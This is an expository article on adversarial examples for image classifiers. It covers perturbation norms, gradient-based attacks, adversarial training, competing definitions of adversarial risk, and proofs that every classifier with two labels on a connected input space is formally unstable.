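# Formal and computational instability of classifiers, and which perturbations count as perceptible

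## Classifiers, perturbations and adversarial examples

A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns one label from a finite list. For example, it may label an email "spam" or "not spam", or label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Since 2013 researchers have known that a photograph can be deliberately altered so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image classifier built from a neural network changes its label. In the most famous case, the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". A classifier is unstable at an input if a small change to that input changes the label. The study of this instability draws on computer security, geometry and the psychology of vision, and much of it depends on defining "small", which is difficult.

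### Images as points

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Putting a picture's *n* values in a fixed order makes them the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a colour image *h* pixels high and *w* pixels wide as a point with 3*hw* coordinates, each from 0 to 1.

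MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 coordinates. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 coordinates each. A photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 coordinates at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The input space is the set of all points that the classifier accepts, here a cube with sides of length 1, and almost every point in it looks like television static.

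A neural network classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. It therefore divides the input space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary, where these regions meet, is the set of points that have inputs with different labels arbitrarily close to them.

For pictures of three grey pixels, the input space is a cube, and the picture *x* = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) is a point in it. Suppose a classifier adds the three values and returns "bright" if the sum is at least 1.5 and "dark" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the flat slice through the cube where the values sum to exactly 1.5. The values of *x* sum to 1.3, so *x* lies on the dark side.

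### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is the difference *r* between an altered input and the original. Most of the literature measures its size with an ℓp norm, a family of distances with the general formula

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Four members of the family matter in practice. For the three-pixel perturbation *r* = (0.2, −0.1, 0) they come out as follows.

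- ℓ0 is the number of values that change at all, $\|r\|_0 = \#\{i : r_i \neq 0\}$, which gives 2.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes without their signs, $\|r\|_1 = \sum_i |r_i|$, which gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, which gives √0.05, or about 0.224.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$, which gives 0.2.

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm and does not come out of the general formula, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count. People call it one anyway. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels rather than altered colour values.)

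One perturbation can be larger than another in one norm and smaller in a different norm. The three perturbations below have the same ℓ1 size, and each is applied to the dark picture above.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | New sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | bright |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.1 | 1.6 | bright |
| (0.2, −0.1, 0) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.2 | 1.4 | dark |

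The first perturbation is the smallest of the three under ℓ0 and the largest under ℓ∞. The perturbation in the last row is larger than the one in the middle row under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the label stays the same because the two changes partly cancel, so direction matters as well as size. The distance from *x* to the decision boundary also depends on the norm. It is about 0.067 under ℓ∞, 0.115 under ℓ2 and 0.2 under ℓ1.

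For a given distance, the ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. In three dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is an ordinary ball, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron. None of these shapes necessarily matches what people perceive as similar.

An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1, which is where the fractions in this literature come from. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 means that each colour value may change by at most 8 on the original scale, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Attackers also clip the result to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, so a red value of 3 can fall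 only to 0.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could change one colour value by 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well outside the limit.

### How adversarial examples came to notice

Attackers were fooling automatic filters long before image networks worked well. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2004 case of getting a spam message past a filter among the field's early problems. The result that drew wide attention to neural networks came in 2013.

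Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an assumption that most people in computer vision held without much thought. If a network labels a photograph correctly, it should also label correctly everything in a small enough ball around that photograph, since a tiny perturbation does not normally change what the picture shows. To test this they took an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces *l*:

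$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *m* is the number of coordinates, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the label *l*, adjusting the weight until the network's label changed. The loss is high when the network gives *l* a low probability.

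"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding small perturbations that caused misclassification for every network and every sample tested. One figure shows altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, all labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of 256 brightness levels. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

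In one control, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, so the networks were not fragile in general. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the decision boundary lies far from a typical image along most random directions but very close along a few special ones. In another control, they tested adversarial examples built against one MNIST model on different models. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair, too high in many cases for the weakness to be an accident of one training run.

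The panda came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*J* is the loss that training is meant to reduce, θ stands for the network's parameters and *y* is the correct label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by the same amount ε in that direction, however steep the increase, which uses the whole ℓ∞ allowance. A demonstration of the method on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, became the field's standard picture. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes its three panels as a clean image of a panda, the perturbation, and the adversarial image that the network classifies as a gibbon.

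The ε in that picture is 0.007. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, a single brightness level, after GoogLeNet converts its inputs to a different scale. A reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would take it for nearly two levels.

They also offered an explanation, which starts with a score that is a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε*mn*. The shift grows with *n*, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With weights of average size 1 and changes of one level, three values shift the score by 0.012, and the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph shift it by 590. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. It is still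 unclear how much of the phenomenon this explains, and Rando and colleagues write that the field has struggled to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

### Attacks, defences and proofs

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. If it fails to find one, that is weak evidence that none exists. The best-known demonstration is Carlini and Wagner's work on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They wrote three new attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the defended networks. They also changed the labels given by an undefended ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

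Adversarial training is a way of training in which the classifier learns from inputs that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST with ε = 0.25 and cut the error rate on single-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. (An ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, which anyone can see. They defended it on the ground that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its usual mathematical form:

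$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

*S* is the set of allowed perturbations, which is an ℓ∞ ball in their experiments, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximisation carries out the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against it. Their attack takes many small gradient-sign steps and projects the result back into the ball after each step.

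A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same on the whole ε-ball around a given input. The ball contains too many images to check one by one. At ε = 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 settings, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 image can hold 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. A verifier therefore has to cover all of them at once. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the share of test images for which a verifier finds such a proof, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. That share cannot exceed the share that survives an attack.

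A threat model states what an attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the picture. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker knows everything about the network, wants it to give any wrong label and may change each colour value by at most ε. Some papers count any change of label as a success, whether or not the original label was correct. Other domains need different limits. A malware author, for example, can rewrite any amount of a program as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is highly limited, but defend it as precise enough to work with. They also argue that a classifier that fails under this model will almost certainly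 fail against more realistic attackers.

Many classifiers still fail under perturbations within ℓ∞ 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists at this limit. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on unaltered pictures and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017, but against a different attack, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Robustness on these 32-by-32-pixel pictures has improved, but slowly.

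### A label has to change somewhere

All this work treats the changed label as an error, but some such changes are unavoidable. If the photograph of a panda is blended into a photograph of a gibbon in very small steps, the label must change from "panda" to something else between two neighbouring blends. With enough steps, nobody could tell those two blends apart by eye. Training can move the point where the label changes, but can remove it only by giving both animals the same label.

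Few people would call that switch a fault, since a half-and-half blend has no correct label. The 2014 panda seems different because the picture plainly showed a panda both before and after the change. But both cases are pairs of nearly identical pictures that the classifier labels differently, so the distance between inputs does not distinguish them. What, then, makes a change of label a fault?

Turnbull and Čevora (2023) distinguish formal from computational instability in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*. A classifier is formally unstable if, for any distance, however small, some input has a differently labelled input within that distance. Computational instability requires this only for distances at or above some minimum, chosen so that a change of that size counts, for instance because a person could perceive it.

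## Robustness defined as a constant label within a ball

The usual way to identify a fault starts from a single input. Let *h* be a classifier, *x* an input and ε a radius under some distance *d*. The classifier is locally robust at *x* if every input within ε of *x* gets the same label as *x*:

$$\forall x' \; \big( d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x') = h(x) \big).$$

The condition concerns one input and one radius, so a classifier can be locally robust at one photograph and not at the next. (No classifier that uses two labels can be locally robust at every possible image, as the blend of panda and gibbon suggests.)

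The condition does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every image and every radius. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, call this property stability and reserve "robustness" for inputs where the classifier is both stable and correct. A certificate normally covers only stability, so a constant function always qualifies for one, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*.

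### Three definitions of a successful perturbation

Let *c* be the function that gives each input its correct label. An attacker changes *x* into a nearby *x'* to make the classifier *h* fail, but papers differ on what *h*(*x'*) must disagree with to count as a failure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions.

| Definition | The perturbation succeeds if | *h*(*x'*) differs from |
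|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *h*(*x'*) ≠ *h*(*x*) | the classifier's own label for the original |
| Corrupted instance | *h*(*x'*) ≠ *c*(*x*) | the correct label of the original |
| Error region | *h*(*x'*) ≠ *c*(*x'*) | the correct label of the altered input |

Prediction change is the failure of local robustness. In the term "corrupted instance", the instance is *x'*, seen as a damaged copy of *x* from which the classifier should still recover the original's label. The error region is the set of all inputs that *h* labels wrongly, and the attacker tries to push *x* into it. Diochnos and colleagues place the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples under prediction change, and the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues under corrupted instance.

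Learning theorists have their own names for two of these. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance form "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region form "exact-in-the-ball". They turn each into a risk, the probability that an attacker can succeed on an input drawn at random from a distribution *D*:

$$R^{C}_{\varepsilon}(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x') \neq c(x)\big),$$

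$$R^{E}_{\varepsilon}(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x') \neq c(x')\big).$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ε-ball around *x*. The name "constant-in-the-ball" is slightly misleading, because the label must be correct at *x* as well as constant across the ball.

### Two cases on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the true label is "low" below 0.5 and "high" at 0.5 or above, and ε = 0.1.

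A perfect classifier also switches at 0.5. At *x* = 0.55 the ball runs from 0.45 to 0.65. The classifier labels 0.48 "low", which differs from both its own label and the correct label for 0.55, so the attacker succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The attacker fails under the error-region definition because the classifier labels every point in the ball correctly.

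A classifier that switches at 0.6 assigns "low" to the whole ball around *x* = 0.45, which runs from 0.35 to 0.55. The correct label of 0.45 is also "low", so no perturbation succeeds under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, moving to 0.52 succeeds because the true label there is "high" and the classifier still returns "low".

If inputs spread evenly over the line, the risks for whole classifiers come out as follows.

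| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switches at 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| switches at 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| switches at 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| always "low" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The corrupted-instance risk is 0.2 wherever the switch lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is the same for the perfect classifier and for one that mislabels a tenth of all inputs. The error-region risk distinguishes the two, but it jumps from 0 to 0.21 when the switch is misplaced by only 0.01, because every input within 0.1 of a mislabelled input counts towards it.

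Where the true label changes more often, the perfect classifier can have a higher corrupted-instance risk than a constant classifier. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the line is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. An attacker can always reach a neighbouring strip, so the perfect classifier has a risk of 1, while always answering "positive" has a risk of 1/2. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves a similar result for strings of bits. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, and the attacker may flip one bit. Over random strings, the perfect classifier has a risk of 1/2, and always answering 0 has a risk of 1/8.

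Measuring robustness by prediction change can also make a vulnerable classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the same kind, in which the label is 1 when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits and the classifier's list has 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 50 bits of a random string on average to change the classifier's label, but at most 11 on average to make the classifier wrong. The attacker can set the 10 bits on the true list to 1, which makes the correct label 1, while the classifier normally still answers 0.

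### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that together make the definitions equivalent. The first, "initial correctness", is that *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*), and it makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent. The second, "truth proximity", is that *c*(*x'*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x'* in the ball, and it makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. Both assumptions are reasonable for the 2014 panda, so that picture is a successful attack under any of the definitions. Truth proximity fails in both cases on the line.

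Balcan and colleagues also describe a narrower definition, with a "constrained adversary", in which a perturbation counts only if it leaves the true label unchanged and *h* gets that label wrong. Neither case on the line is a failure under this definition. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) similarly excludes perturbations that change the label of a chosen reference classifier. The constrained version is probably closest to what people mean when they call the panda a mistake, but checking it requires the true label of *x'*, which is rarely available.

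### The error part and the margin part

The corrupted-instance loss at *x* is 1 if a successful perturbation exists and 0 otherwise. It can be 1 for two reasons. Either *h* already labels *x* wrongly, so that the attacker need change nothing, or *h* is right at *x* but gives another label somewhere in the ball. Zhang and colleagues write this as a sum, for classifiers with two labels:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) = R_{\text{nat}}(h) + R_{\text{bdy}}(h).$$

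The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the corrupted-instance risk. It is the sum of the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that *h* misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that *h* classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the example on the line, the perfect classifier's robust error of 0.2 is all boundary error. The classifier that switches at 0.6 has the same robust error, with 0.1 from natural error and 0.1 from boundary error.

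Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use a slightly different definition. Their "margin area" contains every input, whether or not *h* labels it correctly, that lies within the radius of an input *h* labels differently. For the switch at 0.6, this area runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and overlaps the error region, so adding the two shares would count the inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 twice. The margin area's share of the inputs never shrinks as the radius grows.

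The split also led to a training method. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B_\varepsilon(X)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The sign of the score *f* gives the label, *Y* is the correct label written as +1 or −1, and φ is a smooth loss that is large when its argument is negative. The left-hand term penalises wrong labels, the right-hand term penalises changes in prediction without using the correct labels, and λ controls the balance between them. In the example with the strips, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier and a very small λ leads to the constant classifier. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the objection that the right-hand term pushes the predictions for each original and its altered copy to agree even when *h* labels the original wrongly, in which case training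 makes the wrong label more stable.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed radius

Local robustness gives a yes or no at a chosen radius. The search of Szegedy and colleagues had no radius, and instead looked for the smallest change that produced a given label. The corresponding quantity for any change of label is

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\, d(x,x') : h(x') \neq h(x) \,\}.$$

*h* is locally robust at *x* with radius ε if ρ(*x*) is greater than ε, and not robust if ρ(*x*) is smaller. If they are equal, robustness depends on which label the boundary point gets. For the perfect classifier at 0.55, ρ is 0.05.

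At a single input, the size ρ of the smallest perturbation that changes the label determines the result of the fixed-radius test at every radius except possibly ρ itself. Over many inputs, however, average ρ and the share of inputs that pass at a fixed radius can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A has ρ = 0.05 on half its inputs and 0.5 on the rest, while classifier B has ρ = 0.12 everywhere, and both label every unaltered input correctly. A has the higher average ρ, 0.275 against 0.12. At a fixed radius of 0.1, though, B passes on every input and A on only half. At a radius of 0.2, A passes on half and B on none.

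The fixed-radius test also ignores how much of the ball is misclassified. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) give the example of a medical imaging network that might withstand every small perturbation on 80% of images but often fail under ordinary scanner noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that gets the label right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if fewer images pass the worst-case test. That seems right for random noise, but an attacker needs to find only one misclassified point in the ball.

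Chowdhury and Urner object to using one radius for all inputs, since classes may lie far apart in one region of the input space and close together in another. They propose a ball around each training example with a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example of another class, so balls with different labels never overlap.

### Bounding robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which *h* is correct throughout the ε-ball, taking the original's label as the correct one. It equals 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk on the test set. For a large network nobody can usually compute it exactly, but attacks and certificates confine it to a range:

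certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy on unaltered inputs.

An attack may miss an adversarial example that a better attack would find, so the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and survive the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench's figures under AutoAttack are upper bounds for this reason. A verifier may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust, so the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound. Suppose a network labels 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, 540 of those survive an attack, and a verifier certifies 400 of the 540. The robust accuracy is then between 40% and 54%, because the status of 140 images is unknown.

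Calzavara and colleagues give a small example of a robust classifier that a verifier could fail to prove robust. Three decision trees vote on a label, and the attacker may change one number, now 11, by at most 2. One tree is wrong if the number falls to 10 or below, and another is wrong if it rises above 12. No single change makes both trees wrong, so the majority always gives the right label. A verifier that checked the trees one by one would count two possible wrong votes and fail to prove that the classifier is robust.

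Checking the combinations exactly is NP-complete for general tree ensembles, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Calzavara and colleagues instead train ensembles in which any two trees' thresholds for the same number differ by more than twice the attacker's limit. The attacker's change to one number can then affect at most one tree, so exact checking is fast.

Measured robustness also depends on which inputs are tested. Wang and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and others in which CIFAR-10 networks reached 97% adversarial accuracy on their training images but only 47% on new ones.

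### Correct labels for inputs that nobody has labelled

The prediction-change definition requires no correct labels, and the corrupted-instance definition requires one correct label per test input. The error-region definition requires the correct label of every *x'* in the ball, and nobody has labelled those altered images. Wang and colleagues call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" and use the corrupted-instance definition instead.

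More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. In a construction by Gourdeau and colleagues, every natural input is a string of bits whose first two bits are equal. The correct rule labels each string with either its first bit or its second, and the learner cannot tell which from any amount of training data. An attacker who flips one of these two bits creates an input on which the two rules disagree. Any classifier the learner picks therefore has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under one of the rules, even if it labels every natural input correctly.

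A learner has to assume something about the true labelling to justify any label for such inputs. Balcan and colleagues assume that the true labelling belongs to a known class of functions. Under the error-region definition, their learner guarantees a label only where every function in the class that fits the training data assigns the same label. It would have to abstain on the string with the flipped bit.

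Corrupted instance became the standard form largely because of this difference in what people can measure. Evaluating it against a given attack requires only an ordinary labelled test set. Unlike prediction change, it penalises a classifier that is stable but wrong. It also suits data in which the same input can occur with different labels, where no function *c* exists. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) traces the condition to work on corrupted inputs by Feige and colleagues in 2015, which Mądry and colleagues extended to distances such as the ℓp norms. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) says there is still no universally agreed definition, but describes the minimax form as the most common.

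The drawback is that the test applies the label of *x* to the whole ball without checking it. Gourdeau considers this generally safe for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, but less so for MNIST, where a 3 can easily become an 8. She recommends the constant-in-the-ball definition where a wide gap separates the classes, and the exact-in-the-ball definition where many inputs may lie near the true boundary. Diochnos and colleagues use the error region to define adversarial examples in every setting, and treat prediction change and corrupted instance as ways of estimating it when the true labels are missing.

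## Formal instability and why every useful classifier has it

Local robustness describes a classifier at one input and one radius, while formal instability describes the classifier as a whole. In symbols, Turnbull and Čevora call a classifier *h* on an input space Ω formally unstable if

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists\, x, y \in \Omega : \quad d(x,y) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; h(x) \neq h(y).$$

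The three-pixel classifier returns "bright" when the values sum to at least 1.5, so it labels (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) bright and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5 − ε) dark for every small ε > 0. The two pictures are ε apart. Such arbitrarily close pairs with different labels exist for any classifier that uses at least two of finitely many labels, provided the input space does not fall into separate pieces. Turnbull and Čevora write that the pairs provably exist for any classification problem with finitely many labels, which leaves out the other two conditions.

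### A proof by halving

Suppose a classifier labels one picture "panda" and another "gibbon". If we average the two pictures value by value, the average's label must differ from the label of at least one original. We can then keep the average and that original, discard the other, and repeat.

Each round halves the distance between the two pictures and leaves them with different labels. Any two pictures are at most 1 apart under ℓ∞, so after 20 rounds the remaining pair is less than a millionth apart. Enough rounds bring the pair within any positive ε, which proves formal instability.

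The shrinking pairs also converge to a single picture *z*. Every ball around *z*, however small, contains one of the pairs. The two pictures in a pair have different labels, so at least one is labeled differently from *z*. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at *z* for any radius. Such an input is called an unstable point, and it lies on the decision boundary.

The argument does not depend on any feature of neural networks and covers any classifier that always gives the same picture the same label, including decision trees, lookup tables and the correct labelling itself. Turnbull and Čevora also include humans, although people do not always give the same answer twice. The choice among ℓp norms with *p* ≥ 1 does not matter either, because any ball under one of these norms contains a small enough ball under another. For example, an input that is unstable under ℓ2 is also unstable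 under ℓ∞.

### Connectedness does the work

The halving argument requires every blend of two inputs to be an input too. A more general version requires only that the input space be connected. A set of inputs is open if each point in it has a small ball around it in which every input belongs to the set. A space is connected if it cannot be divided into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. The cube of all images is connected.

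Suppose now that a classifier on a connected space has no unstable point.

1. Every input then has some ball around it on which the label is constant. The classifier is "locally constant".
2. Pick a label that the classifier uses, say "panda". Let *P* be the set of all inputs with that label and *Q* the set of all others. By step 1, every point of *P* has a ball inside *P*, and every point of *Q* has a ball inside *Q*, so both sets are open.
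3. *P* and *Q* share no point and together make up the whole space. Since the space is connected, one of them must be empty. *P* is not, so *Q* is, and the classifier answers "panda" to everything.

A classifier that uses two labels on a connected space therefore has an unstable point. Turnbull and Čevora give essentially this proof in their appendix. They call a classifier "strict" if it outputs discrete labels, and "stable" if every input has an open neighbourhood with a constant label. They conclude that a strict classifier with two labels can be stable only on a disconnected space. (Constant classifiers are an exception that they leave out.)

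In their main text they give a different reason, which is that any continuous map from a compact space to a discrete set of labels must leave some point without a label or give some point more than one. A set of points in *n*-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. The intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] together form a compact space. Suppose a classifier labels every point in the lower interval "low" and every point in the upper one "high". Every point then has exactly one label, the map is continuous, and points with different labels are at least 1 apart. The claim in the main text is therefore false as it stands. The real line is not compact, yet every classifier that uses two labels on it has an unstable point, because the line is connected.

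### Two formulations that come apart

A classifier can satisfy both the formula at the start of this section and the appendix's notion of stability, even though the two look like opposites. One example is a classifier on [0, 1) ∪ (1, 2] that gives the two intervals different labels. However small ε is, the points 1 − ε/3 and 1 + ε/3 are less than ε apart and have different labels, so the classifier is formally unstable. But each point has a neighbourhood with a constant label, whose radius shrinks towards zero as the point approaches 1 but is always positive. The point 0.999 has one of radius 0.001, and 0.999999 has one of radius 0.000001.

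| Input space, with two labels | Connected | Compact | Differing labels within every ε | Has an unstable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2], switch at 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| whole real line, switch at 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3], one label each | no | yes | no | no |
| [0, 1) ∪ (1, 2], one label each | no | no | yes | no |

If ρ(*x*) is the distance from *x* to a change of label, the formula requires ρ to come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the space. An unstable point is an input where ρ equals zero.

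The two formulations agree on every compact space. If, for every n, two differently labelled points lie within 1/n of each other, then in a compact space a subsequence of these pairs converges to a point in the space, and that point is unstable. In [0, 1) ∪ (1, 2], the pairs converge to 1, which is not in the space.

The example is less artificial than it looks, because Turnbull and Čevora's main text gives boundary points no label. If the classifier on [0, 2] gives the point 1 no label, the labelled inputs are exactly [0, 1) ∪ (1, 2]. An ordinary network breaks ties and labels every point of the image cube, which is both connected and compact, so the distinction makes no difference there. It could matter if only natural photographs counted as inputs, since these might fall into separate pieces. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*,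 point out that meaningful inputs generally have no formal description, so nobody can check whether they do.

### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, drew practical conclusions from the same fact. They extend local robustness to all inputs at once and call the result global robustness:

$$\forall x, x' \; \big( d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x') = h(x) \big).$$

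They then prove the following for any classifier that uses at least two labels on real-valued features, and for any ℓp norm with *p* ≥ 1.

- Proposition 2: the classifier is not globally robust, whatever the value of ε.
- Proposition 3: there is an input at which it is not locally robust, whatever the value of ε.
- Proposition 4: its robustness cannot be certified, whatever the value of ε.

The proofs of Propositions 2 and 3 follow the straight line between two differently labelled inputs to a point where the label changes, much as the halving argument does.

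Their running example has a single number as input. The training data are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. A standard software library fitted a linear classifier that returns 1 when

$$0.93198992\,x - 0.64735516 \ge 0,$$

which means that the label switches at *x* = 0.69459459. All five training points get the right label. The point 0.7 is only 0.00540541 above the switch, so the classifier is locally robust there only for ε below that value. The remaining training points are at least 0.29 away from the switch. With ε = 0.005, all five points pass a test of local robustness, yet every input from about 0.6896 to 0.6996 fails it. At the switch itself, the test fails for every ε above zero.

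### Images stored in whole levels

Image files with 8 bits per colour value form a grid of points in the cube, so two different images are at least 1/255 apart under ℓ∞. If ε is smaller than that, the ball around each image contains only that image, and no classifier on stored images is formally unstable. Izza and Marques-Silva show that their negative results hold again once ε is at least as large as the discretisation step. For categorical features, measured with ℓ0, ε must be at least 1 so that one feature can change.

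When colour values lie on a grid, the halving argument can be replaced by a step-by-step one. We can turn the panda picture into the gibbon picture by changing one colour value by one level at a time. At 224 by 224 pixels this takes at most 38,384,640 steps, and the label must change during at least one of them. Every classifier that uses both labels therefore gives different labels to some pair of pictures that differ by one level in one colour value. The pictures in that pair may not look like anything a camera would produce.

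In the 2025 conference version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for such pairs in five public image networks. They used Marabou, a program that proves or refutes statements about networks. They gave it two copies of each network and required the two inputs to lie within ε of each other and the labels to differ. For three of the networks, Marabou found a pair in less than a minute at every ε they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.001. For the other two, it reached the one-hour limit at ε = 0.1. The theorem guarantees that these two networks also have such pairs, so the timeouts are not evidence of robustness. If inputs run from 0 to 1, one can find a pair within 0.001 by starting with two differently labelled test images and halving the distance between them ten times.

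### Whether anyone can certify robustness

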